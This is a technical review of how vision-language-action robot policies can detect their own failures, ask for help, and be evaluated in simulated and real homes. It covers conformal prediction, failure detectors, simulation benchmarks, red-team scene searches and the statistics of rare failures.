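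The obvious substitute, sampling several action chunks from the same image and treating a wide spread as doubt, can flag good actions and miss bad ones. Suppose a soup cup has two handles 12 cm apart, and five of ten samples go to each. The samples lie 6 cm either side of their average, yet all of them would work. If the policy has instead learned to fetch the blue mug in this kitchen and the owner asks for the red one, all ten samples may land within half a centimetre of the blue mug. A robot that asked for help whenever the spread exceeded 2 cm would stop to ask about the soup cup but fetch the wrong mug without asking. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) makes the same point about grasping a cup in several ways.

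The spread among a policy's sampled actions gives some warning of failure. *SAFE* (2025) compared many warning signs on three VLAs in simulation, scoring each by AUROC (0.5 for a useless sign, 1 for a perfect one). Spread among ten sampled actions averaged 0.71, while signs based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens averaged between 0.48 and 0.62. Generating ten samples instead of one made π0 take 1.5 times as long.

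### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Any warning sign needs a threshold at which the robot asks for help. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this threshold from examples with known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that follow instructions. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five options a probability.

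Suppose someone has recorded the right option for nine of the robot's past requests. The engineer will accept missing the right option in 20% of new requests, so the permitted error rate a is 0.2.

1. For each past request, subtract the probability the model gave the right option from 1. The result is a score, and a high score means the model was far off. In order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70.
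2. Compute the rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounding up if necessary. Here it is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth score, 0.55, becomes the threshold.
3. For a new request, keep every option that scores 0.55 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.45.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

If someone asks the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, the model might score them 0.48 and 0.46. Both remain candidates, so the robot asks which one to use. If the person asks for the red mug, the model might score the mug 0.85 and the red cereal box 0.10. Only the mug remains, so the robot fetches it.

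The method works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all the scores are ranked. It has an 8/10 chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the right option stays in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though a worse model asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen scenarios, GPT-3.5 still met their 85% target for correct plans, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for their main model.

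The 80% is an average over many possible sets of nine requests. The true rate for any one set depends on which requests it happens to contain, and would lie between about 57% and 96% nine times in ten. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and adjusted the threshold to allow for this variation. Stricter targets also need more examples. With a = 0.01, the rank is larger than n whenever n is below 99, so the robot has to keep every option and always ask.

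In the kitchen trials, a mobile robot using KnowNo chose the right step in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. But it completed only 76% of the tasks, because KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of step and not the grasp that follows. The guarantee also assumes that the language model receives a correct list of the objects present and that the person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues deliberately included ambiguous requests, so ordinary requests would probably prompt fewer questions.

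### Asking a question or asking for a pair of hands

A person can resolve an ambiguous request with a word, but a question won't help a robot that lacks the skill. Yuan and colleagues built a system that separates the two problems. The policy samples ten possible movement sequences, a learned model predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and chooses among them. "None of the above" is always one of the choices. Conformal prediction then decides which choices remain:

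- If one outcome remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several choices remain, it asks a question, such as whether the block should go in the left or the right hole.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to steer it, and a small extra network learns from the corrections.

The system compares outcomes instead of movements, so ten different grasps that put the cup in the same bin count as one outcome. On two real tasks, people intervened in 5 to 6% of steps, compared with 16 to 26% for a method that requested help whenever several copies of the policy disagreed. But the base policy had only two behaviours for each task, and the test requests resembled the calibration requests.

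General models don't reliably ask for help on their own. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without specific guidance overestimate how well they understand vague commands. Asking targeted questions brought the results closer to what users wanted, but the method has not yet been extended to robots in real environments. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed pieces for a human partner. Their questions nearly always named the piece they might confuse. They asked more often as the wording became vaguer, but the same trend did not appear as the number of matching pieces grew. If that carries over to a kitchen, two red mugs on the counter may not prompt a question. The models' measured uncertainty was also too weak a signal to be a reliable trigger for questions.

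### When the home differs from the calibration data

The guarantee holds only if the new request comes from the same source as the old ones. Suppose that in a dim kitchen with unfamiliar crockery, the model scores the right option below 0.45 in 40% of requests. The old threshold then discards the right option 40% of the time instead of 20%, and the owner gets no warning that the guarantee no longer holds.

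Alarms for failing movements tend to make the opposite error and go off when nothing is wrong, because everything in a new place looks unusual. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns what successful demonstrations look like and gives a high score to anything else. It sets its alarm threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful runs. This guarantees a limit on how many successful runs set off the alarm, but not on how many failures the detector misses.

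Xu and colleagues tested the failure detector FAIL-Detect on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. They then crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel when it had trained with white and grey ones. With thresholds set in the familiar setting, most versions of the detector did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, successful or not. Resetting the thresholds with successful runs from each changed setting helped, but a robot new to a home has no such runs. Xu and colleagues add that many successes in the changed settings were slow or jerky and could arguably count as failures.

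An alarm can also meet its guarantee and still be of little use. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, calibrated an alarm for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that chooses tokens, to miss at most 20% of the moments when the robot needed help. In familiar conditions it caught 82% of them. But only about a third of its requests for help came when the robot needed it, because an alarm based on a weak signal can meet the target only by going off often. With new objects and positions, the guarantee no longer applied and the alarm was right about as often as chance.

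### Reading failure from inside the network

SAFE's detector uses the VLA's internal states. When a VLA is failing, these states tend to drift into the same region whatever the task, so a small network trained on successful and failed runs can detect the drift. In simulation, one version of the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks from its training and 0.78 on new ones. It adds less than a millisecond to each computation.

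SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as part of the failure, although a robot may carry a carrot well until it misses the bowl. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule. The highest suspicion score in a failed run must exceed the highest in a successful run, and scores after the sharpest jump must be higher than scores before it. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing scores 50%. The SAFE figures are for the version that did better in most of the tests.

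| Policy and test | Hide-and-Seek, tasks seen | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks | SAFE, tasks seen | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulation | 85.2% | 83.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |
| π0, LIBERO simulation | 88.5% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 80.1% |
| π0.5, VLABench simulation | 85.6% | 71.3% | 78.8% | 64.1% |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 96.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% | 79.7% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen tasks | 96.8% | 97.2% | 78.4% | 87.8% |

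By the same measure, the best version of FAIL-Detect in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, though those were different tasks. The figures above 90% are impressive, but the new tasks used the same arm and general surroundings as the old ones. In a new home, the lighting, furniture and crockery change as well as the task.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows how a failure detector can look better than it is. The researchers covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. A simple probe of the model's internal states picked out the steps just before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972, but the probe's training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting layouts and random seed. When the researchers shifted the image instead of covering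 it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

The probe also raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run on undistorted images. Some of those runs probably failed, so not every warning was false. Warnings were active in 2.6% of steps, but a run has so many steps that even a low error rate per step can cause several interruptions.

How much an alarm can prevent depends on when it comes. On a real arm, SAFE flagged failures after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper, and in a simulated run, FAIL-Detect raised the alarm as the block slipped. With an alarm that late, a robot could still refold a towel, but it couldn't keep a dropped glass from breaking.

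Detectors that look for unfamiliar situations best suit the failures that the data-gap view describes. They can miss failures caused by shortcuts, which can happen in scenes that look normal. For example, a robot may reach smoothly for the usual mug when its owner has asked for the bowl. A detector trained on failed runs could learn to catch this, but only if those runs included similar mistakes.

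### What a stated probability is worth

A monitor can also estimate the probability of success, but the estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the runs rated at 80% succeed. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that VLAs' confidence was poorly calibrated. They proposed combining confidence scores across several versions of the prompt and rescaling them. Their method needs token probabilities, which flow-matching policies such as π0.5 don't produce.

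*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures how rare the robot's current situation is among successful demonstrations. The method gives each recorded moment a random string of +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict the string from the internal states of the robot's vision-language-action model. Because the strings are random, the network's best prediction is the average of the strings it saw in similar situations. If a situation occurred once, the average is the string itself, and its mean square is 1. Over 100 similar moments, the +1s and −1s mostly cancel, and the mean square falls to about 1/100. A large output therefore indicates a rare situation. A second step uses runs with known outcomes to convert this output into a probability of success.

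Good calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. A predictor that always output π0.5's average success rate had a calibration error of 0.017, compared with 0.062 for VLAConf. But because it gave every run the same number, its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance, while VLAConf's was 0.876. In 300 simulated runs, briefly handing the least promising 10% to an expert policy raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%, while handing over 9% at random raised it only to 89.7%. Huang and colleagues chose which runs to hand over after scoring each one in full, so a live robot would probably gain less. They also recalibrated VLAConf with labelled runs from each changed benchmark, which a robot in a new home would not have.

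### How many alarms a household would hear

A detector that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful tasks has a balanced accuracy of 90%, close to the best results on a real arm. The number of useful alarms depends on how often the robot fails.

| Robot's success rate | True alarms per 100 tasks | False alarms | All alarms | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 39.6 | 5.6 | 45.2 | 4.4 |
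| 90% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 0.1 |

At a 56% success rate, which Helix 2.5 reached in unfamiliar homes, the robot interrupts the owner on about 45 of every 100 tasks. Most of these alarms are justified, but with so many interruptions the robot might save the owner little work. At a 99% success rate, it raises about 11 alarms per 100 tasks, and about 10 of them are false. A household that gives the robot 20 tasks a day would then hear about two alarms daily, and someone who has dismissed a dozen false alarms may dismiss a real one too.

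If a policy succeeds 99% of the time, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real. Conformal prediction can guarantee a rate of 1%, but it needs at least 99 successful runs from the same source as the new ones, and it doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector would still catch.

The alarm threshold can vary by task. Suppose an interruption does harm c, an unprevented failure does harm C, and an alarm always prevents the failure. The robot should then interrupt when the probability of failure is above c/C. If c = 1, it should interrupt above 5% when it might break a glass (C = 20), but only above 50% when it might fold a towel badly (C = 2). This rule requires calibrated probabilities, which is the main practical reason to want them.

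### After the alarm

Stopping seems the cautious response to an alarm, but what it does depends on what the robot is doing at the time.

| When the alarm sounds | If the robot freezes | A better first response |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an empty hand | Usually safe, unless the arm blocks someone | Withdraw the arm, then ask |
| Pouring from a kettle | Water keeps flowing | Tilt the kettle back, then stop |
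| Pressing on someone's hand | The pressure may continue | Reduce the force and move away |
| Carrying a full pan | The pan stays within a child's reach | Set it down on a clear surface |
| A humanoid in mid-step | It may fall over | Finish the step and stand still |

Each of the better responses requires skill, and the policy that just triggered the alarm is a poor choice to carry it out. Mahato and Ren suggest handing control to a separate, validated stopping policy. They also note that aborting or repeating an action does not diagnose the problem or recover the task. The retreat could be a conventional program that lowers the held object along a path that recent camera images show to be clear, though it would still need information about what the robot is holding.

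Retrying makes sense if the grasp missed by a centimetre and the object is unharmed. It helps less if the policy took the wrong mug because of a shortcut, since the same picture will probably lead to the same mug. A different camera angle or a reworded request would at least change the input, but asking for help suits this case better if an adult is nearby and the question is specific. The owner can quickly answer "Is it this mug or that one?", but after "I may be failing" would have to work out what went wrong.

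### Evidence from a new home

To show that a robot can recognise its limits in unfamiliar homes, a company would have to fix the detector and its threshold in advance, using runs from other homes. The alarm should be silent during the test, and each run should continue unless a supervisor sees danger, because stopping at every alarm would hide which alarms were false. Reviewers should also mark when each failure became irreversible, because an alarm after that point doesn't count as a warning. The robot's instructions should include some that are ambiguous, some that are impossible, and some that go against its habits in similar rooms. The detector should also be compared with a simple timer. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, calling in the expert at a fixed time in 9% of runs reached 91.0% success without a detector.

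Researchers should report the results for each home separately. A false-alarm rate of 2% in 25 homes and 50% in the other five averages 10%, even though the robot is useless in those five. A trial the size of Figure's would provide enough failures and successes for a first estimate.

To give a conformal guarantee about new homes, an engineer would have to treat each home, rather than each run, as one example. With data from 30 homes, the engineer could score each home by the highest alarm score in any of its successful runs, and set the threshold at the highest of the 30 home scores. A thirty-first home of the same kind, with the same number and mix of tasks, would then have at least a 30/31 chance, or about 97%, of producing no false alarms. It is hard to ensure that a new home is of the same kind. For example, a threshold based on Figure's 30 Bay Area homes would carry no guarantee for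 a farmhouse in Portugal.

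## Can simulated homes reveal failures before real ones do?

Testing a robot in 30 homes means renting them, supervising every run, and putting the toys and towels back each time. Most studies report only 20 to 40 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Real trials are also hard to repeat, because the light shifts and nobody puts a mug back in exactly the same place. Some tests are too dangerous to run with real people, such as checking whether a robot will hand a toddler a knife. Simulated homes avoid many of these problems, but they help only if the simulated robot fails in the ways the real one would.

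### High scores on a familiar test

The LIBERO benchmark no longer separates strong policies from weak ones. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four policies on LIBERO's largest dataset and gave each 4,500 attempts. Nearly all scored between 90 and 95%, although their performance on a real arm ranged from poor to good.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one feature of LIBERO's scenes at a time and tested ten models. These are the success rates of three of them under five of the seven changes:

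| Policy | Original | Camera moved | New starting pose | Objects moved or added | New lighting | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 85.8% | 81.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 61.0% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 73.0% | 63.3% |

π0 beats π0-FAST by nine points on the original tasks and loses to it by 51 when the camera moves. Changes of camera and starting pose, the two that did the most damage, are routine in a home, where a robot that walks up to a counter never stops in exactly the same spot. A wrist camera helped. With the main camera moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded only 16.8% of the time.

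Newer policies have closed part of the gap. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that its policy scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, with no extra training on the variants. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 98.3% under new lighting, but 69.7% with the camera moved and 66.0% from a new starting pose. If this continues, scores on LIBERO-Plus will saturate too, but they will only measure robustness to the seven kinds of change its designers chose.

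Designers can also misjudge what is hard. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), GR00T N1.7's success rate rose from 72% to 81.5% as the researchers strengthened the distracting objects over three levels. Growing errors in the gripper's position reading cut the model's success rate from 59.5% to 16.5%.

### Checking a simulator against real robots

Researchers judge a simulator by running the same policies in it and on real robots, then comparing the success rates. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the two sets of success rates follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, researchers find the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it and take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. They average these differences over all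 the policies, so 0 means a correct ranking.

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 20% of real trials, and in 50%, 55% and 10% of simulated ones. The correlation is high, at 0.91, but the simulation puts the first two policies in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 20 points, so each has a rank violation of 0.2. The third policy is ranked correctly and has a violation of 0, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 = 0.13.

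Both measures use only success rates, so a simulator can score perfectly while predicting the wrong kind of failure. This would happen if every policy missed mugs in simulation as often as it dropped them in reality.

### Scenes built by hand

BEHAVIOR-1K is a set of 1,000 household activities in furnished virtual homes, offices and outdoor spaces. Each activity has a file that lists the objects involved, their starting states, and the conditions that should hold at the end, such as a jar being inside a cabinet. The robot's score is the share of those conditions that hold when it finishes.

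*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the policy that won the benchmark's 2025 challenge. Eight robotics experts watched recordings of its 500 attempts at 50 tasks. Missed grasps were the most common error, but the robot also put a chicken on the shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge.

End-state scoring also leaves out what happens during the task. In one task, the robot had to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It left the door open and scored 3/4, even though it had also dropped the mixer. Rasouli and colleagues' safety score gives no credit for an object that the robot dropped, mishandled or left tipped by more than 30 degrees, so the result falls to 2/4. A second version also requires that supporting objects, such as a chopping board, not fall or move more than 10 cm.

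Across 20 tasks, the first safety score lowered the winner's average only from 0.256 to 0.239. The drop was small mostly because the robot often got stuck before it could do damage, or because the violation had already made it fail. The winner still averaged about 0.9 violations per attempt. When cooking cabbage, it met none of the conditions but averaged 1.5 violations involving supporting objects. A more capable policy would have more chances to break things. Even the stricter scores cover only objects named in the task file, so knocking a vase off a nearby shelf does not lower them.

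The study also casts doubt on whether simulated trials repeat exactly. When the researchers reran the winner's published network with the official random seeds, scores on three tasks differed from the posted ones by more than 27 points. They suspect the cause is tiny differences in how the simulator draws light and shadows.

Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, generate cluttered scenes automatically from a library of virtual rooms and objects.

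1. The software picks a room, a target object, a camera position and a place for the robot to stand.
2. It moves other objects close around the target or on top of it, and lets them settle under simulated gravity.
3. A planner that knows where everything is attempts the task. If it fails, the software discards the scene.
4. The policy attempts the task, and the software checks whether, for example, the target has left the surface.

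None of the five policies tested had a success rate above 30% on any of the eight tasks. With clutter around the target, the best three picked it up in 18.0%, 17.2% and 14.1% of scenes, and none retrieved an object from a drawer. Success was less than half as high with five or more objects near the target than with none nearby, mainly because the arm went for the wrong object.

Those three policies also tended to succeed in the same scenes. All three succeeded in 38 of the 1,000 scenes, compared with about 5.5 expected if their results were independent. Guru and colleagues attribute this overlap to the policies' shared training recordings. Only 17% of a sample of 396 recordings had four or more objects near the target. This fits the data-gap view, although some scenes are probably easier for any policy.

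Hand-built scenes leave out much of a real kitchen. BEHAVIOR-1K treats most objects as rigid, which limits tests with cloth, food or anything that depends on friction, and it simulates liquids only roughly. The third step in Guru and colleagues' method removes every impossible task, so their scenes can't show whether a robot would decline a request for a mug that isn't there.

### Copies of real rooms

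Reconstruction builds a simulation from a real place instead of a designer's model. SIMPLER, an early system, put simulated objects and a simulated arm in front of a photograph of the real background, and its rankings of policies matched those from real-world tests. But a flat photograph works only for a camera that stays still, and most VLAs now use a camera on the moving wrist. PolaRiS, a system by Jain and colleagues, rebuilds the room in three dimensions.

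1. A person films the room for two to five minutes, with a printed marker in view to set the scale, and films the robot separately.
2. Software represents each as a large number of small coloured discs, called Gaussian splats, and adjusts them until they reproduce the video. It also extracts a solid surface for the physics simulator, so that objects can touch it.
3. The software attaches the robot's discs to its simulated joints, so that they move with the arm.
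4. A generative model turns a few photographs of each object into a 3D copy.
5. A person arranges the scene, estimates the objects' weights and defines success.

This takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually under an hour in total. Small visual differences, such as missing shadows, disrupted the policies' behavior so much that simulated results did not rank them accurately. Jain and colleagues therefore train each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. After this training, the correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9 over six scenes and was 0.81 in the worst.

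The extra training makes the policy less sensitive to odd-looking images, so it may hide some visual mistakes that the original policy would make in a real kitchen. The simulated physics is also less detailed than the images. Friction and other contact settings are the simulator's defaults, and the tests cover only rigid objects. Jain and colleagues say soft bodies and complex contact remain difficult. The scanned room doesn't move, so someone would have to model a cupboard separately before the robot could open it.

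### Scenes generated by a video model

The third kind of test home has no physics simulator. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team describes an example in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025).

1. The team trained Veo 2, a video generator, further on robot recordings. Given the current camera images and the arm's next positions, it predicts what the robot's four cameras will show.
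2. Each trial starts from a real picture. To create a new scene, an image editor changes the overhead view, for example by adding a soft toy, and another version of Veo fills in the other three views.
3. The policy returns its next movements, Veo generates the resulting images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds.
4. People watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

The team compared Veo's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. Veo ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted how much four kinds of change would hurt one policy, with a correlation of r = 0.86 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06. The videos showed why some attempts failed. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana.

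A video model can also simulate hazards safely. In one generated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand next to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The policy behaved the same way when the team rebuilt these scenes with real props.

The generator can handle cloth or liquid without hand-written equations, but its output doesn't have to follow the laws of physics. The team saw an object appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else, and small objects were especially difficult. Jain and colleagues found that Ctrl-World, an openly available video model, often generated false events when the arm touched objects. Its rankings had a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.22.

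Many of these errors make policies look better than they are. Both video models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they are in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes models that show a successful lift after a missed grasp, which would hide the largest group of failures in Zhang, Qi and Zheng's count. Special training cut the average error in DreamTrue's predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a physics simulator, not a real robot. *ProWorld* (2026) reduces the problem by adding failed attempts to the training data. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real ranking of two policies when they were sped up to generate video in only two refinement steps.

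| Source | Test home | What researchers compared | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | Hand-built rooms | Five policies picking from clutter | 0.79 |
| Jain and colleagues | Scanned rooms | Four policies in each of six scenes | 0.9 on average |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | Video model | One policy under four kinds of change | 0.86 |
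| *PlayWorld* (2026) | Video model | 18 policies | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | Video model | Three policies on four tasks | 0.95 |

The differences between these figures mean little. A correlation over four or five policies can shift a lot if one of them gets lucky in testing, and a high correlation is easier to get when the policies range from terrible to good. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a video model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model, as a much-improved household policy could.

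### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues use real trials to correct the simulator's errors. They run the policy in a large number of simulated scenes and repeat a small, randomly chosen part of them on a real robot:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the repeated scenes

Suppose a policy averages 70% success in simulation. In 60 scenes run both in simulation and in reality, it averages 65% in simulation and 55% in reality. Subtracting that 10-point gap from 70% gives an estimated real success rate of 60%. This estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is, but it is more precise than the real trials alone only if simulated and real results are positively correlated across scenes.

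In one set of tests, a policy had to pick up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The correlation between paired simulated and real results was 0.72, and combining them gave the same precision as real trials alone with over 25% fewer real trials. For another policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When the researchers left out π0's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had reproduced the difference between hard and easy positions, but not the smaller differences among the easy ones.

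*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to scenes made of Gaussian splats. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, adapt the approach so that testers can check the result after every real trial and stop when it is precise enough, though their examples are synthetic. All these methods estimate an average, so they help a company decide whether a new policy is better than the old one, but they do not search for specific failures, such as a kitchen in which the policy breaks a glass.

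### Searching for failures

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) does this without running the robot under new conditions or simulating its movements. An image editor changes the first picture of an attempt, for example by turning the light blue. Software then compares the policy's internal states for the edited picture with those for normal ones. The predicted failure rate is the share of edited pictures that produce abnormal internal states.

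Across twelve changes and more than 500 real trials, the predictions for two policies were off by 10 and 19 percentage points on average. They included a drop in one policy's success from about 65% to 10% when the table height changed by a few centimetres, but almost no change when a person stood close by. About an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success raised success there two- to sevenfold. The method can't detect changes that don't show in a picture, such as a heavier mug.

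In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) search for difficult scenes in LIBERO. Their program adjusts 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, camera and light, and the colours of the table and its reflections. It runs the policy four times in each scene and keeps difficult scenes that produce different internal states in the policy, to avoid finding the same weakness repeatedly. Fine-tuning the policies on their own successes in these scenes made them more robust than training on scenes from simpler searches.

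The program ignores scenes in which all four attempts fail, because some are impossible and none provides a successful attempt to learn from. But a policy that fails 90% of the time in a scene has about a 66% chance (0.9^4) of failing all four attempts, so the program will usually discard that scene, even though a household would want to know about it.

Both searches look for failed tasks, while *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for accidents. Its program records where the gripper usually travels and grasps, and puts a hazardous or fragile object there. If the chosen accident doesn't happen, the program moves the object closer to the arm's path and tries again, up to ten times. This produced the accident in 64.9% of trials with OpenVLA and 95.5% with π0.5, mostly while the robot was doing or attempting its task. These rates measure how easily a search can provoke an accident,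 so they don't show how often one would happen in a home.

### Known changes and unknown failures

Each of these searches varies only what people listed in advance: twelve changes to a picture, 25 numbers, or one object and the accident it should cause. Simulation finds surprises within these lists, such as the effect of the table height, but it is much weaker at finding kinds of failure that aren't on them.

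Simulated homes can still reveal failures if somebody looks at more than the score. No rule in BEHAVIOR-1K checks for shoes in the fridge, and the experts found them by watching recordings. Watching recordings is slow, but general AI models can't yet replace the experts. When Guru and colleagues asked four such models to sort videos of attempts into success and four types of failure, the models' average accuracy ranged from 28% to 52%.

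A simulated home cannot reveal a failure that depends on something the simulator leaves out. For example, a cat asleep under a duvet combines soft cloth, hidden contact and an animal that reacts, and current simulated homes model each of these badly or not at all.

The best evidence that simulation can predict a new failure is the two Veo scenes that the team reproduced with props. But a language model had selected scenes that contained a hazard, and the team reported only examples. It did not count the predicted accidents that did not happen in reality or the real accidents that Veo missed.

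A trial like Figure's could supply those counts. Before the robots arrived, the company would scan the living room in each of the 30 homes, which would take less than a working week at under an hour per room. Engineers would list every kind of failure they expected. Separate reviewers, who had not seen that list, would list every kind they saw in the simulated runs, and the company would seal both lists. Any failure that then occurred in the real homes and was only on the reviewers' list would be one that simulation revealed and the engineers had not expected. Real failures on neither list would be ones that simulation did not reveal. With current reconstruction methods, the company could try this with the toys in the living rooms but not with the towels or the beds, because both involve cloth.

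## How rare failures are counted

A test the size of Figure's would miss most rare failures. A failure that happens once in 1,000 trials has only about a one-in-three chance of occurring in 420 trials (1 − 0.999^420 ≈ 0.34). The success rate from such a test reflects ordinary performance fairly well but is a poor guide to how often accidents happen.

### What 237 successes in 420 trials establish

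Helix 2.5 completed 237 of its 420 trials in unfamiliar homes, or 56.4%. For a measured rate p over n trials, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.564 × 0.436/420) ≈ 0.024

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, from about 52% to 61%. If Figure repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate.

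This calculation assumes that the 420 trials are independent, but Figure ran them in 30 homes, an average of 14 in each. Dim light or a cramped bedroom affects every trial in that home, so 14 trials in one home are less informative than 14 in different homes. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per home and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same home. With 14 trials per home and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.3, so the 420 trials give about as much information as 183 independent ones. The interval widens to 49–64%, or to 46–67% if ρ is 0.3. Success counts for each home would be enough to estimate ρ, but totals for each chore are not.

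### Ruling out a failure nobody has seen

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each task and completes n independent tasks without a failure. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rate is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

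Twenty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 15%. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. For a household that gives its robot 20 tasks a day, one failure in 1,000 tasks means one every 50 days.

Figure allowed its robots 12 minutes to fold four towels. At 12 minutes each, 3,000 trials would take one robot 600 hours, not counting the time people spend crumpling the towels again. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* lists these resets among the reasons robot testing is more expensive than language model testing. The result applies only to the version of the policy tested, so a company that retrains every month has less time to run the trials. Simulated trials can add evidence only if the simulator reproduces the rare failure in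 question.

Longer chores require each step to be more reliable. If a chore has 20 steps and each works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot finishes 0.99^20, or 82%, of its chores. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 98%. To finish 99 chores in 100, it can fail only about one step in 2,000. By the rule of three, showing that takes 6,000 steps without a failure. That is 300 chores, so counting steps instead of whole chores saves no testing.

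### Counted failures on real robots

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four policies on a cheap tabletop arm with imprecise motors and some play in its joints. They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task and ran it 20 times on each of four tasks, for a total of 320 rollouts. Wall-X, one of the policies, is a VLA from X Square Robot. The last column shows how often a policy recovered from an error, out of its chances to do so.

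| Policy | Move a pen | Sort blocks by colour | Pack snacks in a box | Put a pen in a holder | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 1 of 31 |
| Wall-X | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 39 |
| π0.5 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 26 |

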